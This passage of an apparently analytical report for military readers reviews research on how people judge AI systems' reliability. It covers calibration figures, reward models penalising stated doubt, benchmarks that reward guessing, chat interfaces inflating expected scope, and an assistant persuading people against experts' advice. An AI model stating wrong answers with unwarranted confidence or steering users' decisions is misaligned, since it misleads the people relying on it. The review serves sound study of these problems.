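| 60% for all ten answers | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% for every right answer, 85% for every wrong one | 0.37 | 1.00 |

The officer who rates every answer 60% is perfectly calibrated by this measure, but her ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check. The officer who rates her answers either 95% or 85% is badly overconfident, but anyone who notices that the 85% answers are the wrong ones can use her ratings to find every error.

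The middle column of figures below gives the results of the experiment in which 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The last column gives the results of a later experiment that varied the wording.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default text | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
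| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| **ECE (lower is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, readers rated the right one higher about 59 or 60 times in 100. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 times in 100. The models therefore had usable information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached readers.

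The readers' poor calibration came mostly from trusting the models too much, especially on multiple-choice questions. The size of the overestimate depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. They picked roughly equal numbers at each level of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o answered 63% of the experiment's trivia questions correctly, but 85% of the larger sample they came from, so a reader who knew roughly how accurate the model normally was would have overestimated it here. The choice of questions is a less convincing explanation for the low AUC, since the models' internal confidence separated right from wrong much better on the same answers.

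### Length and stated confidence

In the later experiment, another 179 people read answers in nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence with three lengths. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" in a long explanation, a short one or a single sentence with no reasons. With GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34, while the single sentences had about 9.

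Readers believed the answers more when the model wrote that it was sure, which is reasonable. They also believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare sentences. But the extra hundred words in a long explanation didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare sentences, and the data favoured no real difference between the two.

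Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. With GPT-3.5, for example, the reader would see "not sure" when internal confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. Calibration and discrimination improved for all three models (last column of the table).

However, nobody in the experiment used such a system. The researchers simulated it by keeping only the ratings where the wording a participant saw happened to match the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which inflates the result. Averaging over every cut-off they tried for GPT-3.5 still showed an improvement, with an AUC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20.

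The explanations differed in their reasoning as well as their tone. To get a "not sure" version, the researchers told the model to explain why it was not sure. In one case, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered a physics question with option A, but its short "not sure" explanation ended by naming option D as correct. Readers who doubted that answer may have been reacting to the contradiction. A further experiment with 81 people partly avoided this problem by having the models rewrite their default explanations in a more or less confident tone, and it gave similar results.

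Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the models better, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose their own answer after reading the model's. They got 51% right with GPT-3.5, which itself got 52%, and 45% right with PaLM 2, which got 47%.

Knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't reveal the right one. Suppose a model gives option A a 40% chance of being right, and the reader has no idea which of the other three is more likely, so each has a 20% chance. A is probably wrong but still the best choice, so a reader who knew these odds would give the same answer as one who trusted the model blindly. Participants went along with the model 82% of the time. When they switched, they were right 33% of the time, but would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept the model's answer.

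### Why fluency is weaker evidence about a model

People normally have good reason to trust fluent, detailed writing. An analyst who can write three clear paragraphs about a particular radar has probably studied it, because plausible detail is hard to invent and a colleague may notice the invention. A language model can write just as clearly about anything without extra effort, and it has no reputation to lose if the details are wrong.

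Fluent detail is good evidence that an answer is right only if it is much more common in right answers than in wrong ones. In an invented example, half of all answers are right, and a human expert writes fluently and in detail for 80% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones. Fluent detail then raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to 80%. If a model writes that way for 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, fluent detail raises the chance to only about 51%. Readers who have learned from people to trust fluent detail will be far too confident in the model's answers.

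Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use statistics to explain why a model can write fluently and still get facts wrong. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. It learns grammar and spelling almost perfectly because their patterns recur constantly, but it can't work out a birthday that is missing from its training data, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues proved, for a simplified case, that the rate of false answers about such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because they appear so often in the data.

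This result applies to a model before the later stages of training, which reduce such errors. A military system can also give the model the reports it needs. But much of what a staff officer wants to know, such as which battalion held a river crossing last Tuesday, is recorded in few places, like a person's birthday, rather than in many, like a country's capital. If the relevant report is missing, the model's answer about the battalion may be just as fluent. Abbreviations are also likely to cause errors. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different expansions, all wrong.

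The evidence for this account is uneven. Steyvers and colleagues varied length and stated confidence and showed directly that both affect belief, but they did not compare fluent answers with clumsy ones. Some of their participants' trust in the default text may have come from what they had heard about chatbots, in which case worse prose would not have reduced that part of it.

### How training can reward confident wording

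After training a language model to predict the next word, developers usually train it on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so any bias the raters have can end up in the language model.

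Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such a bias in models from 2023. They gave 284 exam questions to nine models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2. With an ordinary prompt, only about one answer in twenty expressed any confidence or doubt. When the researchers asked for such expressions, most of the models expressed confidence more often than doubt, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, versions without preference training leaned towards doubt and preference-trained versions towards confidence.

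They then gave an open-source reward model short answers about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, those with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and doubtful ones scored −1.86. The human choices used to train the model showed a much smaller bias against doubt. Doubtful phrases appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Raters also slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones.

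Training of this kind can mislead people just by making a model leave out its doubts, because people treat a statement with no sign of doubt as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply, and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer. People relied on plain openings about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones.

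Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. The model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), the same calculation an operator can use to decide when to follow a recommendation. That threshold is 75% when *L* is 3, but when *L* is 0, as on most benchmarks, the model should always guess.

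On a factual test called SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. GPT-5-mini would therefore be the better model for an intelligence staff, even though it ranks lower on accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the way models write is another cause. Once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation is text that fits it, so the model writes an explanation that justifies the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) offers some support. Models in that study assigned higher confidence to answers presented as their own than to answers presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, the models' confidence was close to zero when the user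 gave the answer and as high as 60% when the model did.

### Do current models still overstate their confidence?

The most recent findings on models' confidence depend on whether researchers ask a model for a number or look at the wording of its answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to state their confidence as a number on six sets of questions. The models' confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, and on easy ones most models were underconfident.

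One of their tests had models guess the age at which a person would die and state the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true chance was just under 10%. Across all versions of this test, confidence matched scores much more closely for models that reason at length before answering. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score was 54.2%, while ordinary chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and an average score of 52.8%. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

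Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in every category. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst by far was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro. An armed force that buys a cheaper or faster version of a well-calibrated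 model can't assume that version is equally well calibrated.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash state their confidence in each answer to 99 trivia questions. The stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.94 for Sonnet and 0.96 for DeepSeek, but these figures are rough because each model made fewer than ten errors. Rewording the request for a confidence number moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold, which could change what an operator sees if the display hides or flags answers below a cut-off.

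Asking the same question again was a poor check on accuracy. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers, and two of Sonnet's eight, were the same in all three repeats. If an officer re-asks a question to be safe, getting the same answer in different words is weaker evidence that it is correct than it seems.

Wording is less dependable than numbers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, had 13 models hedge when uncertain on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it. They let a phrase such as "I think" mean something different for each model, and checked only whether that meaning stayed the same. For GPT-5, the typical confidence behind a phrase differed from the confidence behind a particular sentence by an average of 11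 percentage points within one set of questions, and by 26 points when applied to a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, at 8 and 12 points, but its confidence varied little from phrase to phrase. A reader who learned how much confidence a model's "probably" expressed in logistics would have to learn it again for intelligence.

Models also differ in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and counts refusals as zero. At launch, the best model scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero. On a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the best score in autumn 2026 was 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other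 10%. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three. Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer in only 4% of such cases. These figures include wrong answers however they were worded, so they don't show how many sounded confident.

The best current models can produce a useful estimate of their own reliability when asked. That is a real change from the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, but it doesn't help an operator whose display doesn't request the estimate.

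### Would a trained staff officer judge better?

Steyvers and colleagues used quiz questions, models that are now old, and civilian participants who knew little about the subjects. Some of these limits matter more than others for a military reader.

Knowledge of the subject is the factor most likely to change the result. A logistics officer who reads that a bridge will carry a tank may know that it won't. She can then reject the answer and replace it, which the participants couldn't do. But believing that one knows the subject is not enough. With GPT-3.5, participants who rated their own expertise in a subject above 50% had an AUC of 0.60, which was not reliably different from the 0.58 for the rest. Real expertise has limits too. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists misjudged most cases. Officers also often ask a system about things they don't know.

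The difference between a quiz and staff work probably matters nearly as much. The trivia participants were told not to look anything up, while an officer can open the original report or call the unit. Telling doubtful answers from safe ones helps an officer decide what to check, even without knowing the right answer. Better wording improved AUC without improving the participants' own answers, but it could improve an officer's answers considerably if the officer has time to check. No experiment described here tested that.

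Being a civilian probably matters least, since there is no obvious reason military training would make a long, orderly paragraph unpersuasive. Steyvers and colleagues point out that longer academic peer reviews also seem more convincing, even when they contain no more information.

The age of the models affects two measures differently: how much readers overestimate accuracy and how well they spot errors. If readers believe 80% of what a system writes and its accuracy rises from 55% to 95%, they go from overestimating its accuracy to underestimating it, even if they read as before. They may not get better at spotting the remaining errors, and could get worse, since a better model's mistakes may be subtler as well as rarer. Nobody has repeated the full experiment with the models of late 2026.

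Experience with a system should help people judge when to rely on it, but it may help less if the system is overconfident early on. Zhou and colleagues also had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game, showing them after each round whether relying on the system had been right. When emphatic wording always went with right answers and doubtful wording with wrong ones, players learned the pattern in about 20 rounds and made the right choice 97% of the time overall. Another group saw five wrong answers worded confidently in the first 20 rounds. In the later rounds, when the wording was reliable again, they still made the right choice only 86% of the time. A group that had instead seen five right answers worded doubtfully recovered to 98%.

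Staff officers seldom get quick feedback, and for a course of action they may never get any. Seeing a model's answers may also make them more confident, and they may pass that confidence on. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who saw a model's answers became more confident in their own, particularly when they also saw the model's stated confidence, and they gradually answered faster. If a commander asks an officer "are you sure?", the officer may sincerely say yes, more because the model's answer was well worded than because of anything the officer has checked.

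## Why does a conversational interface make people expect too much of a system?

Clearer wording might help an officer judge a chat assistant's answer about a missile's range, but it wouldn't tell her whether the assistant can also plan a river crossing. Probasco and colleagues argue that chat interfaces encourage operators to assume it can, which would be a case of scope-level overestimation.

### A box that accepts any question

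Probasco and colleagues looked at vendors' demonstrations of military software built on language models. Some showed an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, look up facts about the countries at war, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to an uncrewed vehicle. They were concerned about combining this breadth with an interface that encourages operators to think of the software as something like a human companion. Probasco and colleagues expect operators to push the software beyond the tasks on which it has been thoroughly tested unless they know which tasks those are.

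This could happen gradually. Suppose an analyst asks which radar emits a certain signal and gets the right answer. She then asks which unit usually operates that radar, where the unit will go next, and what her own brigade should do about it. Each question follows naturally from the last, and the text box and helpful tone stay the same, but the task changes from looking up a fact to predicting an enemy's choice, and then to planning.

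Operators are much less likely to expect too much of a line-of-sight calculator. They choose a point and get back the areas visible from it, with nowhere to type a question about the enemy's intentions. The calculator is also easier to test, because testers can compare its output with real terrain.

However, the controls of a single-purpose tool show what kind of task it does, but not the conditions in which it works well. The flood-mapping model from Houston will accept an image of a German town, and software tuned to judge the public mood from posts in one dialect of Arabic will process posts in another. Replacing a chat box with a form would stop operators from asking the wrong kind of question, but they could still use the tool in conditions where it works poorly.

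Probasco and colleagues reasoned from demonstrations and did not observe operators. A version of their paper published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators, but it includes no measurements. The argument holds only if people who see a system succeed at one task expect it to succeed at others where it will fail. If a friendly manner also raises expectations, human-like cues must increase trust. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly separately and with civilians.

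### From one success to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Online participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

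For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimates of how it would do on the other, so people did not assume that a model that could do one thing could do everything. The researchers had to search for pairs that would change the estimates. A small language model trained on the judgements could predict from the questions whether someone would revise an estimate, with an AUC of 0.81. The predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that people learn more readily from failures than from successes.

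A language model's success at one task doesn't predict its success at others in the way people expect. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly calculated an economic quantity but failed a basic arithmetic question. It kept track of players swapping positions in a football puzzle, then failed an almost identical one. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

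Inferring one ability from another works reasonably well for people. An economist can usually do arithmetic, because economics courses require it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarizes this line of research as showing that people are good at predicting a person's performance on one task from their performance on another, but poor at making the same prediction for a language model. The habit may be hard to unlearn. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

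A more capable model can produce worse results if users expect too much of it. Vafa and colleagues compare a model that can do only arithmetic with one that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. A user who correctly limits the first model to arithmetic gets 100 right answers and none wrong. A user who decides that the second model is good at mathematics gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second user is worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as it often would in targeting.

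To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. If *b* is a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, the score for one question is

*b* if the answer is right, and α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong.

Here α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. The researchers averaged the scores and scaled them to run from 0 to 1. A user with a given α should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), the same rule as for following a single recommendation. The table shows three of the eight models.

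| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when users required 50% confidence and worst when they required 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can place false confidence in larger models when mistakes have serious consequences.

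The reversal is small, though. At 99%, GPT-4 and Alpaca, a far weaker model, differ by only 0.013, and the researchers estimated the scores from just 500 pairs of questions. The level of the scores is more worrying than their order. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means that people would have given every model in the study around a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

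These beliefs also came from the small model that imitated the participants, not from people deciding where to use a system. Each participant saw only one answer from an unnamed model before revising an estimate. The study did not compare a chat box with any other interface, so it supports the claim that people generalise badly about language models, but not that chat makes them do so.

### Do human-like cues add to the trust?

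The most relevant experiments for a military reader are in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants carried out a simulated drone mission with a robot adviser. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right.

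In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or the same robot projected on a screen. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference.

The second experiment, with 423 people online, varied how human the adviser seemed. An animated humanoid that spoke, gestured and reacted to participants' choices advised one group. A motionless machine with a camera spoke the same words to another. For a third group, the same machine explained the task aloud but gave its verdicts only in a text box. Participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the machine that used text. Holbrook and colleagues found a modest effect of human-like interaction, but the machine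 that used text was nearly as persuasive as the other two.

The high rate of switching is less irrational than it looks. In a choice between two options, people who disagree with an adviser should switch if they think the adviser is right more often than they are. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. They also had little chance of discovering that the robot's advice was random. Someone who is right 72% of the time would agree with an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time in about 8 rounds out of 12, compared with about 6 for the random robot.

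Participants had no reason to think the robot was good at the task. It had told them that it was programmed to process imagery and that it could be wrong. That was apparently enough for them to defer to it, which makes the experiment a fairly pure example of scope-level overestimation. People who thought the robot more intelligent also deferred to it more, but participants overall didn't rate the humanoid as significantly more intelligent than the machines.

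Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task was nothing like real target identification, and their participants were students and online volunteers. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the US military cadets they studied changed a moral judgement after written advice, whether the adviser was a humanoid robot or a person.

The result is even weaker for text chat. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. The most human-like version had a first name, a human icon, a warm, informal tone and a varying response speed, and it asked follow-up questions. People rated it about 0.4 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the most machine-like version, but no more competent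 or intelligent. In a game afterwards, they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, and the amounts were practically the same for both versions.

The average concealed apparent differences between countries. Human-like design increased Brazilian participants' stated trust, while one of the human-like versions reduced it among Japanese participants. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so these differences are tentative, but an alliance that gives the same assistant to several national forces might want to check for them. The conversations were also about everyday subjects such as food, so the results are weak evidence of how people behave when the stakes are high.

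People did write more to the human-like chatbot. This could matter even if trust stays the same, because a longer conversation has more opportunities to drift from tested tasks to untested ones. The researchers didn't look for this drift.

Describing a language model as a companion can change what people think it is capable of. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 people either watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who saw the companion video gave the models higher ratings for cognitive abilities such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.47 for everyone else). But trust in the models' output was highest after the tool video, at 4.77, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31.

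The same researchers then had 604 people answer factual questions with help from a fictional language model. Participants gave the same answer as the model between 74% and 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video did make participants more careful with answers that contradicted themselves, which they followed 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. This experiment still tested only whether people believe individual answers. Someone who thinks a model can reason might rely on it no more than others do for facts, but be more willing to ask it for a plan.

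A friendly manner can even make an assistant less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK whether to approve a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. Some participants got a neutral assistant with no personal touches, while others got one that praised their questions and used emojis, one that explained everything in terms of their job or hobbies, or one that did both. The neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most, though not significantly more than the one that did both. Between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, with no clear difference between versions.

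An experiment by Yazan and colleagues shows that an AI assistant with a plain manner can change people's decisions. They also suggest that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, but their design can't show that, because the assistant always had the last word and no group heard the same objections from a person.

A chatbot's apparent competence affects users' trust more than its friendliness does. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, instructed a Gemini 2.0 chatbot to display different levels of warmth and competence. Raising competence from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. The same change in warmth increased it by 0.6 points, almost all of it between the lowest and middle levels. An armed force that removes the jokes and greetings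 from an assistant but still lets it sound expert about everything will therefore leave the larger cause of trust in place.

The evidence on other cues is thinner:

- **First-person language.** *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), a review of ways to make generated text less human-like, includes work in which the pronoun "I" increased trust in some contexts.
- **Personality.** In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people's trust in automation rose after they used a chatbot whose personality they had configured. A comparison of trust before and after can't separate the effect of the personality from that of using a chatbot that worked.
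- **Dialect.** *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) tested whether people rely more on a model that uses the speech style of their own social group. Yazan and colleagues report that they relied on it less.
- **Voice.** Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used only text and suggest that voice might have a stronger effect. Holbrook and colleagues' talking machine was slightly more persuasive than the one that used text, but it also reacted to people's choices, so the voice may not have been the reason.

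On this evidence, the friendly manner that worries Probasco and colleagues is a smaller problem than the wide range of tasks the system appears able to do.

### Can operators find the limits by asking?

A chat interface also gives operators a way to find out what a system can't do. They can ask a chat assistant where a figure came from, change an assumption or set it a problem with a known answer, whereas they can't ask a line-of-sight calculator how old its terrain data is. Since people respond more readily to failures than to successes, a few well-chosen test questions could quickly correct inflated expectations.

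Chen and colleagues' second study offers some support for this. Participants who had seen the companion video rated language models' cognitive abilities at 5.83 if they hadn't yet used the fictional model, and at 5.41 if they had. But half of the fictional model's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, so its faults were much easier to notice than those of a good current model.

A more realistic test, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), had less encouraging results. In the study, 248 people used a language model agent, which can act as well as write, for everyday jobs such as booking flights and making payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan or step in while the agent was carrying it out. This helped them fix some errors, but it didn't bring their trust closer to the agent's actual performance.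 The researchers think plausible but faulty plans misled participants. A well-organised course of action could mislead a staff officer in the same way.

Operators who ask an assistant about its limits may get a useful estimate of whether an answer is right, but they cannot learn from the assistant which tasks an army has tested it on unless someone has included that information in its instructions or reference documents.

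A stronger objection to Probasco and colleagues is that the language models of late 2026 are competent at far more tasks than the ones Vafa and colleagues studied. An officer who uses a current model only to correct grammar may be making a bigger mistake than one who asks it to check a supply plan. The fact that nobody has tested a model on a task was once a good reason to expect it to fail, but is now often only a reason to be unsure.

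Competence in civilian tasks doesn't carry over to every military task. Probasco and colleagues note that an enemy tries to hide its most valuable and rarest capabilities, so a model may have few examples to learn from, and some of those may be deceptions. A model's success at summarising logistics reports is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a decoy.

Surveys suggest the public is fairly cautious about language models. According to *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), people generally trust them less than they trust experts, online search, or friends and family, but more than newspapers and television. Regular users trust them more than other people do, which could be because they have seen how capable the models are, or because people who already trust the models use them more often.

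People may also hold back when they have to act. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), participants trusted language models' general qualities more than they trusted using them for a particular health question. If officers are similar, some may speak highly of an assistant but still not trust it with a plan. Neither study compared people's expectations with the models' actual performance, so they can't show whether anyone expected too little.

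### What would settle the question for military users

The two views could both be right about different tasks. Officers may expect too much of an assistant when it forecasts an enemy's movements and too little when it checks fuel calculations. An average of their trust across all tasks could look well calibrated and hide both errors. These invented figures show how:

| Task | Model's measured accuracy | Officers' expectation |
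|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact in unit reports | 95% | 85% |
| Checking a supply plan | 90% | 70% |
| Forecasting an enemy's next move | 50% | 80% |
| **Average** | **78%** | **78%** |

A useful experiment would measure, for each task, how accurate officers expect an AI assistant to be and how accurate it is. Military exercises are a good setting because the opposing side's real orders show whether a forecast was right. Officers would estimate the assistant's accuracy on each task, then decide which tasks to give it and which to do themselves.

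To test whether the chat interface is the cause, half of the officers would use an open chat box and the other half would use the same model through a menu of labelled tasks, with an option to request something else. If the chat users expected more of the enemy forecasts, or delegated more of them, the result would directly support Probasco and colleagues' argument. If both groups expected the same, the problem would be officers' beliefs about language models in general, and changing the interface would do little to fix it. Varying the assistant's tone and voice within each group would show whether human-like cues matter in this kind of work.

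The officers would also need to use the system for weeks, with feedback where the exercise can provide it. If conversation helps people find a system's limits, the chat users' estimates should move towards the measured accuracy faster than the menu users' estimates.

Researchers could answer part of the question sooner with usage records from platforms such as GenAI.mil. Comparing users' tasks with the tasks testers have covered would show how often people use the system for something untested. Testers would then have to measure how well the model performs on those untested tasks to tell whether people were wrong to use it for them.

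## How should a system word its uncertainty?

The same 90% can mean different things depending on how a system words it. Probasco and colleagues compare the statement "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that social unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. They class the first as a prediction and the second as a form of awareness, and they argue that the second gives operators a better understanding of the risk. That seems right, but even a record of past cases can leave out most of what an operator needs to judge it.

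### What a percentage leaves out

Suppose a system watches a foreign city for three warning signs: rising food prices, a transport strike and a surge of hostile posts about the government. It finds 20 past cases in which all three appeared, and unrest followed within four weeks in 18 of them. (These figures, like the rest of the example, are invented.) The rate is 90%, but 20 cases are too few to pin it down. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range for the true rate:

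(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

An observed rate of 90% has a 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) of about 70% to 97% if it comes from 18 of 20 cases, and about 89% to 91% if it comes from 1,800 of 2,000. A screen that shows only "90%" does not show this difference, whether it words the figure as a forecast or as a record.

Small samples are normal for events like uprisings. Probasco and colleagues estimate that there are at most hundreds of uprisings to learn from, compared with orders of magnitude more weather events.

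The choice of past cases matters as much as their number. Suppose 12 of the 20 cases came just before an election, and unrest followed in all 12 of those but in only 6 of the other 8, or 75%. If no election is due now, 75% is the more relevant rate, with a range of 41% to 93%. The operator also needs to know how common unrest is without the warning signs. If it broke out in 16 of 20 ordinary four-week periods in the same cities, the risk is 90% with the signs and 80% without them.

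The two statements also describe different events, and unrest is much more common than an uprising. If 3 of the 18 outbreaks grew into uprisings, the same record supports a 15% chance of an uprising (3 cases out of 20), not 90%.

All of these calculations, including the range of 70% to 97%, assume that the present case resembles the past ones. If the government has since gained the power to shut down mobile internet, the old cases may be a poor guide, and the formula will not reflect that. Probasco and colleagues point out that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

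| Wording | Sample size | Comparison cases | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a 90% chance of an uprising" | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| "Unrest followed in 90% of past cases with these signs" | Hidden | Partly shown | Hidden |
| "Unrest followed in 18 of 20 past cases with these signs" | Shown | Partly shown | Hidden |
| The same, plus "all before the government could shut down mobile internet" | Shown | Partly shown | Shown |

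Probasco and colleagues offer their example as an argument and did not test it on readers. Some operators will read "in 90% of past cases" as just "90%". The wording's most likely benefit is the one that status displays had over commands, which is that operators have to decide whether the current case is like the past ones and may notice that it isn't.

### Words for probability

Intelligence analysts have traditionally expressed likelihood in words, which readers have often misunderstood. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by Sherman Kent, gives an example. In 1951 Kent, a historian who later headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, worked on an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". An official asked him how likely that meant, and was startled when Kent said about 65%, because he had read the phrase as much lower. Kent then asked the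 colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent proposed giving a small set of words fixed numerical meanings. US intelligence agencies now have a scale of this kind in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards for analysis:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
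| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates likelihood, which is the chance that an event will happen, from confidence, which describes how good the basis for the judgement is, including the quality of the sources. Probasco and colleagues use a coin to illustrate uncertainty that more data cannot remove, and the example also shows why likelihood and confidence need separate labels. After thousands of tosses, an analyst can be highly confident that a coin is fair, yet the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50%. Under the directive, analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

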